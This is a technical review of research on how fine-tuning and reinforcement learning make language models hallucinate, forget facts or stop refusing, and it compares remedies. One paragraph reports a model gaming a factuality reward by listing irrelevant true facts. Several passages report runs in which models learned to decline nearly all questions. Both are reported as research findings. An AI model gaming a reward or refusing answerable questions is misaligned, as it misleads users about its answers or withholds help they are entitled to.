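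Krishna (2024), in *AttackQA*, did this on a small scale for a cybersecurity assistant based on Llama 3 8B. Each of the 22,802 training questions came with five documents, including the one with the answer. Krishna then added 3,323 examples by reusing some of the questions for which the search system had missed the right document. These examples had only wrong documents and an apology for not having the answer.

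The fine-tuned model still made things up in at least one published case. It was asked the purpose of KOPILUWAK, a tool that attackers use to profile their victims, and given documents that didn't mention that purpose. It answered that KOPILUWAK compresses and encrypts data. The original Llama model responded to the same documents by saying it didn't have the answer. One case can't show how often this happens, but refusals made up only an eighth of the training data, and the rest trained the model to respond as if the answer were always there.

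A developer can also leave the model unchanged and choose which of its answers to show. Joren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from the model's stated confidence and whether the retrieved documents were judged sufficient to answer the question. Withholding the answers most likely to be wrong raised the share of correct answers among those shown by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. However, this method requires an extra check for each answer.

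## Correct answers reached through false reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can contain false statements even when the answer is right. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" after writing that the mountain is in Arizona and 3,000 metres tall. The correctness filter would keep this question because it checks only the answer. If the developer then trains the model on the whole response, the training data will include the false statements.

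### How reinforcement learning rewards a whole response

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses. For each question, the model produces a group of complete responses, called rollouts, each with its own reasoning. A program or a second model then gives each rollout a reward, typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, converts the rewards into advantages:

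Advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes the text of a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so if a rollout with a positive advantage contains the false statement "the mountain is in Arizona" and the correct answer "Mount Everest", training reinforces both.

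### How much the model remembers

Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether models memorize these false statements. They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on about 3,600 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and QuALITY. The QuALITY questions are about particular stories and articles, which were included in an extra round of pre-training but not in the prompt.

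For each training question with both correct and wrong rollouts, the researchers picked a correct one at random. GPT-4.1-mini looked for a false statement in its reasoning, using the story or a web search as a reference, and turned the statement into a multiple-choice question. For the Everest example, the question would be "Where is Mount Everest located?", with Arizona as one of four options. The researchers put these questions to each model before reinforcement learning and at eight checkpoints during it. Recall is 1 if the model chooses the false statement and 0 if it doesn't, and the memorization score is:

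Average recall at all checkpoints after the model wrote the statement − recall at the last checkpoint before

Suppose a model wrote the Arizona claim between the third and fourth checkpoints. If it didn't choose Arizona at the third checkpoint but chose it at four of the five later ones, the score is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The table gives average scores across the six models, in percentage points:

| Where the false statement came from | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
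|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with correct answers | 5.66 | 4.01 |
| Questions not used in training | 0.47 | −0.13 |
| Rollouts with wrong answers | −0.17 | −1.98 |

Across both datasets, recall of false statements from rewarded rollouts rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 points for statements the models never trained on. The comparison with false statements from rollouts that earned no reward for a correct answer is good evidence that the reward causes the difference, because the models trained on those statements too. Scores were similar with PPO, an older algorithm that calculates advantages differently.

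The increase is modest, and it mostly strengthens errors that the models already tended to make. On QuALITY, the smallest Qwen model chose the false statement 70% of the time before training on it and 76% afterwards. But these statements were common, appearing in between 27% and 55% of the reasoning sentences in a sample of correct rollouts, depending on the model and dataset. Accuracy on test questions also rose, by about 9 points on QuALITY and 3 on TriviaQA over two epochs, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

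Retracting a false statement did not help. On TriviaQA, the only dataset where the models often corrected themselves, the scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by 0.08 points on average. When one of the researchers checked the labels by hand, 87% of the "retracted" labels and 91% of the others were right. Errors at that rate would shrink a real difference by only about a fifth, so they would not hide a large one.

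The models also became less likely to reject the false statements. When "none of the above" replaced one of the other options, the share of questions on which the models chose it fell by 7.23 points on average after training on the statement. That share showed no consistent change for questions outside the training set, and it rose for statements from rollouts with wrong answers. A model could choose "none of the above" because it favors an answer that isn't listed, so the choice doesn't necessarily amount to admitting ignorance.

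A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. On QuALITY, it reduced the average memorization score by only 0.52 points. The researchers tried only one commonly used penalty strength, so a stronger penalty might reduce the score more.

The main limit of this evidence is that it measures recall by multiple choice. A model that picks Arizona from a list may never give that answer when a user asks an open question, and Atmakuru and Goyal don't claim that it will. They also measured the probability the model assigned to each false statement given the original question, which is closer to ordinary use. That probability rose sharply after training on the statement and stayed higher, while the probability of statements from questions outside the training set did not rise comparably.

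### Why questions with few correct responses do the most harm

False statements had higher memorization scores when they came from questions with fewer correct rollouts. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this follows from how GRPO calculates advantages.

If one of eight rollouts is correct, the average reward is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.33, so the correct rollout has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, or about 2.65. If seven are correct, the average is 0.875 and the standard deviation is again 0.33, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.125 / 0.33, or about 0.38. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero.

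| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Total for the correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A false statement in a group's only correct rollout therefore gets seven times as much reinforcement as a false statement in one of seven correct rollouts. The ratio is the same in versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, where the advantages are 0.875 and 0.125.

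Hard questions do the most harm per false statement, but not necessarily per question. A group with four correct rollouts has four chances to contain false statements, and the combined advantage of those rollouts (last column) is larger than that of a single correct rollout. The harm also depends on whether the same false statement appears in the wrong rollouts. If all eight rollouts place Everest in Arizona, the positive and negative updates roughly cancel.

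Difficulty could also matter because hard questions probably involve facts the model knows less well, which may be easier to overwrite. The experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of the advantages.

### Choosing questions by pass rate

Questions that the model nearly always answers correctly are the safest, but they teach it little. If all eight rollouts are correct, the model learns nothing. If seven are correct, training mainly discourages the one wrong response and only weakly reinforces any false statements in the correct ones.

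Developers who use reinforcement learning usually want questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, because questions it always or never gets right give no training signal. For example, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, built part of their training data from trivia questions that their model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. This method of selection suits mathematics, where even one correct solution may teach a reusable method, but a single correct answer to a recall question may be a lucky guess.

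A lenient pass mark like SliCK's would therefore keep the recall questions that are riskiest here. Requiring at least five correct rollouts out of eight would limit the advantage of each correct rollout to 0.77. The developer could apply this rule at every training step using the existing rollouts, so a question that was too hard at first could enter training later. However, Atmakuru and Goyal did not train a model without the hard questions, so the benefit is unproven. The rule might also reduce accuracy somewhat, as strict filtering did in supervised fine-tuning.

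### Checking the facts in the reasoning

A more direct remedy is to check the reasoning itself. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, developed a method that gives different sentences in one rollout different advantages:

1. Split the reasoning into sentences.
2. Have a separate model compare each sentence with Wikipedia passages about the question. A supported sentence scores 1, a contradicted one scores −1 and any other scores 0.
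3. Add the average sentence score to the reward for the final answer, and calculate the rollout's advantage as usual.
4. Reverse the advantage for contradicted sentences in rollouts with a positive advantage, and for supported sentences in rollouts with a negative one.

If a passage places Everest in Nepal, training would make the sentence that places it in Arizona less likely, even though the final answer was correct. The model can also learn from a true sentence in a rollout that ended in a wrong answer.

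Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. On HaluEval, where the model judges which of two answers is correct, accuracy rose from 48%, about chance, to 83%. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 38% to 58%. Both gains are measured against the model before this training, so they include the benefit of ordinary reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison on HaluEval and a mathematics test, the method also did better than GRPO that rewarded only the final answer.

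Li and Ng did not measure whether the model still memorized false statements from its reasoning. Their method could miss many such statements, because a sentence that the passages neither support nor contradict keeps its rollout's advantage. If the passages don't include Everest's height, a correct answer would still reinforce a claim in the reasoning that Everest is 3,000 metres tall.

Wang, Yang and colleagues compared rewards based on a model's full reasoning, on the model's own summary of it, and on the final answer alone. Checking every claim in the full reasoning took a lot of work, and it improved answers based on a supplied document but made long answers from memory less accurate. The researchers suspect that the checker treated tentative or corrected steps as false claims, so they used the summary instead. A summary takes less work to check, but it can omit retracted statements,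 which the models in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment retained just as well as other statements.

Atmakuru and Goyal also argue that reasoning that proposes a false fact and then retracts it may be sound as a whole, and that penalizing the false step could discourage the model from exploring and correcting itself. That would be a serious problem in mathematics, but probably a smaller one for simple recall, since retraction did nothing to prevent memorization.

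Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, also reward factual accuracy, but they check only the claims in the final answer. Their method is for long answers, which have no single gold answer to match. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of claims that were supported from 45% to 68%, and the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 29.

Their first attempts show how a model can exploit such a reward. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many true facts about immigration law. To prevent this, the final reward included a bonus if a second model preferred the answer to one from the original model. This reward ignores the reasoning, so it would still reinforce false statements in it if the final answer was accurate.

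### Comparing answers with and without reasoning

Reasoning can help a model recall facts that it misses when answering directly, but it can also lead the model away from a correct answer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared Qwen3 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions with and without reasoning. Reasoning corrected wrong answers on 11.7% of the questions and made correct answers wrong on 7.5%. When asked which country administers Christmas Island, one model correctly answered Australia without reasoning. With reasoning, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

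The MARGO method puts eight responses in each GRPO group, six with reasoning and two direct answers without it. Suppose three of the six responses with reasoning are correct, and so are both direct answers. Five of the eight responses are then correct, so each correct one has an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. If all eight responses used reasoning and half were correct, the advantages would be 1 and −1. The direct answers therefore weaken the reward for reasoning on questions that don't need it.

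If both direct answers are wrong, only three rollouts are correct and each has an advantage of 1.29. Training then reinforces any false statements in their reasoning more strongly than in the ordinary group. MARGO addresses reasoning that leads to wrong answers, and it may do little about false reasoning that leads to right ones.

The researchers also chose the training questions by comparing the two modes. They collected six answers in each mode to about 76,500 TriviaQA questions and kept those with a large gap. For Qwen3 4B, they kept a question if all six answers with reasoning were correct and none of the direct ones were. They also kept it if at least five direct answers were correct and reasoning did far worse. This left 5,660 questions, or about 7%. The table gives average accuracy on six factual tests:

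| Training method | Training questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model, with reasoning) | – | 22.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO, with reasoning | Selected | 23.3% |
| MARGO | Random | 22.9% |
| MARGO | Selected | 25.5% |

The method and the selection each achieved little alone, but together they raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Random questions often have the same result in both modes, and then the direct answers add little information. A filter based on only one mode can't identify the useful questions, because it doesn't measure the gap between the modes. These tests counted refusals as errors, so they don't show whether the model invented fewer answers.

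### Effects on refusals

If only correct answers earn a reward, a refusal scores the same as a fabricated answer. In a group with one correct rollout, both have an advantage of −0.38, so training discourages admitting ignorance as much as making something up. Kalai and colleagues criticized benchmarks for creating the same incentive.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by training four Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems. All four then refused fewer unanswerable questions. One Qwen model refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, raised its refusal rate to 85%. This usually lowered scores on answerable mathematics problems by up to 5 points, though on one small test three of the models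 lost between 7 and 10 points.

Refusal also spread to factual questions. The same model declined 99% of the unanswerable ones, such as "Where are all aliens located?" But the researchers used only mathematics questions to test whether it wrongly refused answerable ones. A model that declined nearly every factual question would also score 99%, so this result doesn't show that the model could distinguish facts it had learned from those it hadn't.

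Other evidence also suggests that this kind of training tends to reduce refusals. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which reasoning training reduced appropriate refusals by 24% on average, though across only two pairs of models. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that reasoning models made up more information about things that don't exist, but giving a model more room to reason did not increase the rate, which suggests that the cause is the training rather than the length of the reasoning.

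The order of training may matter too. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that models trained with only SFT or only reinforcement learning could make more factual errors than models without reasoning, and that combining the two stages helped. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes the effect of the full sequence as still debated.

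A small reward for refusing can reverse the trend. Wang, Yang and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. After training with this reward and the summary check, Qwen3 4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 66% to 29%, and its correct answers rose from 34% to 45%. Early in training, the model learned to refuse, and its accuracy improved more slowly.

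Too large a reward for refusing has the opposite danger, that the model learns to decline nearly everything. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small Qwen model that answered 70% of its school mathematics problems correctly when it attempted them. A correct answer earned 1 point, so refusing should become the better policy once it earns more than 0.7 points. No run with a refusal reward below this level ended in near-total refusal, but runs with a high enough reward did. A developer should therefore set the reward for refusing well below the model's average success rate, but above its chance of correctly guessing an answer it doesn't know.

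## Ways to limit the harm without removing the questions

Sometimes a developer wants the model to learn new facts. If a company trains an assistant on its product catalogue, deleting every question the model can't already answer would remove the facts the company wants to teach. Other developers don't need the model to learn new facts but have too many examples to test. At SliCK's rate of 170 answers per question, testing a million questions would take 170 million answers, and testing long answers claim by claim also requires a teacher model.

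Several methods keep the questions and change the training instead. Some let the model learn the new facts, and others prevent it.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation penalizes a model for drifting away from its own earlier predictions. Kaplan and colleagues used it in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on known questions for one epoch, so that it learns the answer format.
2. Freeze a copy of this model as the teacher.
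3. Continue training the model on known and unknown questions together, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's probabilities.

The loss in step 3 is:

Loss = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_distill = average over the answer's tokens of τ² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss. KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p, and is zero when they match. The weight λ was 1. The temperature τ was 0.5, which concentrates the comparison on the most likely tokens.

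Suppose the answer to "Where is Benedict located?" is a single token, and the teacher assigns 10% to Hubbard County, 60% to Texas and 30% to Louisiana. Ordinary SFT would raise Hubbard County towards 100%. With λ = 1 and τ = 1, the combined loss is lowest halfway between the teacher's probabilities and the gold answer, at 55% for Hubbard County, 30% for Texas and 15% for Louisiana. The right answer is now the student's most likely one, though well short of certain, and Texas is still twice as likely as Louisiana. If forgetting comes from interference, this smaller change should disturb fewer of the facts stored nearby.

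The table compares methods on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using the same 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown questions as the earlier comparison with the filter. The last three columns show accuracy on facts not in the training data.

| Training | New facts learned | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 95% | 78.0% | 43% | 14% |
| Self-distillation | 93% | 90.8% | 58% | 13% |
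| Correctness filter | – | 95.8% | 60% | 4–5% |

Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell 2 points from its early peak under self-distillation, compared with 15 under ordinary SFT. The filter still preserved these facts best. But when the three categories are weighted by how common they are in the development data, the filter leads self-distillation by only about 2.5 points, compared with 13 over ordinary SFT. The self-distilled model was less accurate by those 2.5 points, but it learned more than 7,000 new facts. In the two larger models, self-distillation kept accuracy on HighlyKnown facts at about 95%, almost as high as the filter did.

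When the teacher was the base model, which had not learned the answer format, the student learned new facts more slowly and did worst on the old ones. Teachers saved after the first epoch also gave worse results, presumably because they had started to forget. A larger λ reduced forgetting but slowed the learning of new facts.

Keeping the weights close to their earlier values was much less effective than keeping the predictions close. Kaplan and colleagues tried four such methods, and the best was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, the model scored 83.4% on HighlyKnown facts. Another method, which protects the weights that seem most important for known facts, gave a score of 86.9% when applied strongly, but the model then learned only 44% of the new facts.

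A further test used 10,000 invented place names. Applying the penalty only to the 76 tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probability reduced forgetting from about 10 points to 3. The full penalty worked equally well, but applying the penalty to 76 random tokens didn't help. The balance among plausible answers therefore seems to be what needs protecting.

Self-distillation requires enough known questions for the first epoch, but the developer doesn't have to test the whole dataset to find them. The developer does have to run both the teacher and the student at every training step. The experiments measured forgetting, so they don't show whether a self-distilled model invents fewer answers to questions it can't answer.

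### Training only the attention layers

If the new facts are unwanted, the developer can train only the attention layers and freeze the rest of the model. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues described earlier, a model trained this way learned almost no new facts and scored 93.1% on held-out HighlyKnown facts. That is within three percentage points of the score with filtering, and the method doesn't require testing the model on each question first or running a teacher model.

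However, the model learned the task slightly less well. It answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly, compared with 99.9% for the model trained only on known questions. Learning to answer short questions is easy, and the drop might be larger on a harder task.

It is unclear how well this works for larger models. In an appendix on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the researchers write that training all the attention weights does not prevent forgetting, so the developer must train only one of the four weight matrices in each attention layer. But the results they cite show the opposite, with 93.1% for all the attention weights and 90% to 93% for single matrices. A developer with a larger model should try both versions and measure forgetting in each.

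### Both methods on ordinary instruction data

In the Alpaca experiment, Kaplan and colleagues tested both methods on general instructions, where facts appear only incidentally. They trained each model for five epochs on the raw data, without labels for what it knew. A larger model then judged how often each trained model's replies to 200 instructions were better than reference replies, with ties counting as half.

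| Training | Replies preferred (after epoch 4) | Held-out known facts (after epoch 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Both methods preserved more facts than ordinary SFT, and self-distillation did so without making the replies worse. But the differences are small. On the 229-question factual test, self-distillation beat ordinary SFT by about 13 questions. The untrained model's preference score varied by two points between runs, which is more than the difference between self-distillation and ordinary SFT in their preference scores.

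Early stopping would have preserved factual accuracy but produced worse replies. Under ordinary SFT, factual accuracy peaked at 86.9% after the third epoch, higher than either alternative's final score, but fell to 80.3% by the fourth, when the replies were best. Gekhman and colleagues warned about this conflict between stopping points.

### Ending with known examples

KnownPatch changes only the order of the training data. Dang and colleagues moved a small number of known examples to the end of training, after the unknown ones. Learning unknown facts weakens the model's attention to names, and the final known examples are meant to restore it.

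They tested this mainly on their invented people, with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In the hardest case, every fact before the patch was unknown. The control model trained on the same examples in random order. A patch making up 5% of the data recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy. A 20% patch brought the model very close to one trained on a same-sized dataset of only known facts. On real questions from EntityQuestions, the 20% patch did slightly better than the all-known dataset. The patch also helped with types of fact it didn't include. For example, a patch covering only death years, universities and subjects of study also improved accuracy on birth years.

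KnownPatch needs far fewer knowledge tests than the filter. For a dataset of 100,000 questions, a 5% patch requires 5,000 known questions. If a quarter of the questions are HighlyKnown, as they were for PaLM 2-S, the developer can find them by testing about 20,000.

The all-known dataset doesn't fairly represent what the filter would keep. If 95% of the questions are unknown, the filter keeps only the other 5%, which are the examples in the patch. The missing comparison is a model trained on the patch alone. If that model recalled old facts equally well, the only reason to include the unknown questions would be to teach new facts. The accuracy tests covered facts the model had known before, so they don't show how many new facts it still recalls after the patch.

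### Teaching the facts first

Another approach is to teach the model the missing facts before training it on the questions. But simply adding an earlier stage of training on those facts can do just as much harm. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown birth years during continued pre-training instead of SFT. Accuracy on known birth years was 56.0%, compared with 65.5% when that stage used only known facts. With ten times as much data, and therefore more weight updates, the figures were 13.0% and 81.7%.

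Prereq-Tune avoids this by storing the facts in a part of the model that the developer can remove. Liu and colleagues, who gave the example of John Estes's birth year, used two LoRA adapters:

1. Turn the facts in the training answers into separate statements, such as "John Estes was born in 1987", and paraphrase each one 15 times.
2. Train a "knowledge" adapter on these statements.
3. Freeze the knowledge adapter and train a "skill" adapter on the original questions and answers, with both adapters in place.
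4. Remove the knowledge adapter and use the base model with the skill adapter alone.

During step 3, the model can get each answer from the knowledge adapter, so training shouldn't teach it to guess. Surprisingly, the skill adapter then works with the base model's own knowledge, even though it was trained with the knowledge adapter in place.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and included a filtered training set. For short and multi-step questions, the researchers used a test based on SliCK to select the ones the model already knew. For long answers, they kept people and medical subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more than 1,000 views a month, though page views are only a rough guide to what a model knows. The long-answer scores are the percentage of claims that were correct.

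| Task | Ordinary SFT | Filtered data | Prereq-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (PopQA) | 46.4 | 45.3 | 47.9 |
| Questions comparing two things (HotpotQA) | 61.8 | 59.5 | 65.0 |
| Questions linking two facts (HotpotQA) | 26.0 | 24.4 | 26.2 |
| Biographies | 32.7 | 41.2 | 45.3 |
| Descriptions of medical subjects | 69.9 | 65.9 | 74.4 |

Prereq-Tune had the best score on every task, while filtering did worse than ordinary SFT on all but biographies. On PopQA, filtering got 24 fewer of the 2,152 questions right than SFT did, which could be chance. The researchers also used a validation set to choose the number of epochs, and filtering had barely helped PaLM 2-S when training stopped at the right point.

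Prereq-Tune's extra training data, which consists of invented facts, doesn't explain its success. For biographies, it scored 45.3% when trained entirely on fictitious people, while ordinary SFT on the same fictitious biographies scored 15.4%. Separate adapters also seem to be necessary, since training one adapter on a mixture of statements and questions gave only 40.7% on PopQA.

Removing the knowledge adapter also removes the new facts. The final model answered 4.0% of its fictitious training questions correctly, about the same as a model that had never seen them. Prereq-Tune is therefore an alternative to the filter for developers who don't want the model to keep those facts. Developers could keep the facts by leaving a knowledge adapter in place. In one test of this with new fictitious people, the model answered about 95% of questions about those people correctly, but the test did not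 measure whether the adapter harmed older knowledge.

The method can also teach refusals. The developer leaves some invented facts out of the knowledge adapter and uses "I don't know" as the answer to questions about them. Because the people are fictitious, the developer knows without testing that the model lacks those facts. But the gain over relabelling real questions was small. The share of known questions that the model wrongly declined fell from 35.5% to 33.6%, and the share of unknown questions it declined barely changed.

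### Softening the training on doubtful facts

PRISM keeps every word of the training answer but discourages the model from becoming too confident about the doubtful ones. Xu and colleagues give each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1, which is higher when its facts have weaker support. A sentence that depends on a riskier one takes on the higher score. The loss is then:

Loss = L_SFT + λ × average over factual words of α × (−ln(1 − p))

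Here p is the probability the model gives to the next token of the training answer. The added term grows as p approaches 1, so it discourages overconfidence. The weight α equals the risk score if this token is already the model's most likely next token and would remain so after losing a share of its probability equal to the risk score. Otherwise, α is zero.

Suppose a token has a probability of 80% and its closest rival has 10%. A risk of 0.3 would lower the token to 56% and raise the rival to 22%, so the penalty applies. A risk of 0.7 would lower the token to 24% and raise the rival to 38%, so the penalty is zero. A sentence with the maximum risk of 1 never incurs the penalty, because its tokens would lose all their probability.

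This makes PRISM quite different from the correctness filter. The risk score reflects how well supported a statement is, not whether the model has learned it. If the model doesn't know a fact, the gold answer usually won't be its most likely prediction, so the penalty won't apply until training makes it the most likely.

The researchers trained three base models on 265,568 conversations and extracted about 3.3 million facts from them beforehand. They compared PRISM with NOVA, which selects whole examples by familiarity and quality, but did not compare it with the plain correctness filter. The factual score is the average of three tests, and the general score is the average of four tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

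| Model | Factual: SFT | Factual: NOVA | Factual: PRISM | General: SFT | General: NOVA | General: PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 74.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 74.1 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.0 | 74.9 | 75.7 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 67.2 | 72.9 | 47.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 |

The factual gains over ordinary SFT are between 0.5 and 2.7 points. They also depend on λ. On the smallest model, two of the four values tried gave a lower factual score than ordinary SFT. Two of the three factual tests supplied five retrieved passages with each question, and the third checked whether replies agreed with a reference text, so these results provide little evidence about what the models recall from memory.

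### How many new facts an adapter can take

LoRA is a popular way to add facts because it leaves the original weights untouched, but the adapter can still change how the model answers other questions. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 1 to 3,000 unknown facts. In some runs they added 1 or 10 known facts, or 1 or 10 paraphrases, for each unknown fact. They tested the model on 21,036 questions, including 2,732 that it had originally answered correctly under every prompt.

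The adapters had room for the facts. They learned practically all of them in sets of up to 500, and 98% of a set of 3,000. The side effects appeared much sooner:

| New facts | Known facts added for each | Questions declined | HighlyKnown facts that became Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | – | 3,189 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 758 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 153 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 409 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 512 |
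| 100 | 0 | 1 | 314 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 618 |

The original model declined 15% of the questions. After training on only ten new facts, it declined none and answered "Alençon", the name of a French town, 9,393 times.

Training on one new fact left 758 refusals (second row), while training on one new fact and ten known ones left none (third row). Confident answers to known questions may therefore teach a model to stop declining. If so, a dataset filtered for correctness would do the same. This is a guess, because no run used known facts alone.

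Pletenev and colleagues recommend mixing in known facts because it often reduced the overall rate at which questions moved to a worse knowledge category. But in every row of their table that used ten known facts per new one, more HighlyKnown facts became Unknown than when no known facts were added. With 3,000 new facts, this ratio did reduce the overall rate, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts, which could explain the reduction.

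Adding paraphrases made the new facts easier to learn but could do more damage to the model's other abilities. The original model scored 67.7% on MMLU. It scored 57.9% after training on 3,000 new facts, and 44.1% when the training included ten paraphrases of each fact. These runs used a fairly high learning rate and lasted ten epochs without early stopping, so a lower learning rate or fewer epochs might do less harm.

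### Choosing a method

Training is a poor way to store facts that change often, such as prices or office-holders, because every change requires more training, which brings a new risk of forgetting. With retrieval, the developer only has to update a document. Pletenev and colleagues say that retrieval needs an external source, slows down the reply and can distract the model with irrelevant text. They did not test it against their adapters.

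In the table, "direct" means an experiment compared the method with the relevant alternative, and "inference" means the choice follows from other evidence.

| Situation | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New facts unwanted, few examples | Correctness filter, or Prereq-Tune if the extra work is acceptable | Direct: the filter preserved known facts better than self-distillation or attention-only training, but scored below Prereq-Tune in a separate experiment |
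| New facts unwanted, millions of examples | Attention-only training | Direct for 16,000 short questions, where it came within three points of the filter; inference for millions of examples |
| New facts wanted | Self-distillation | Direct: it forgot far less than ordinary SFT and four weight-based methods while learning almost as many new facts |
| Facts that change often | Retrieval | Inference |
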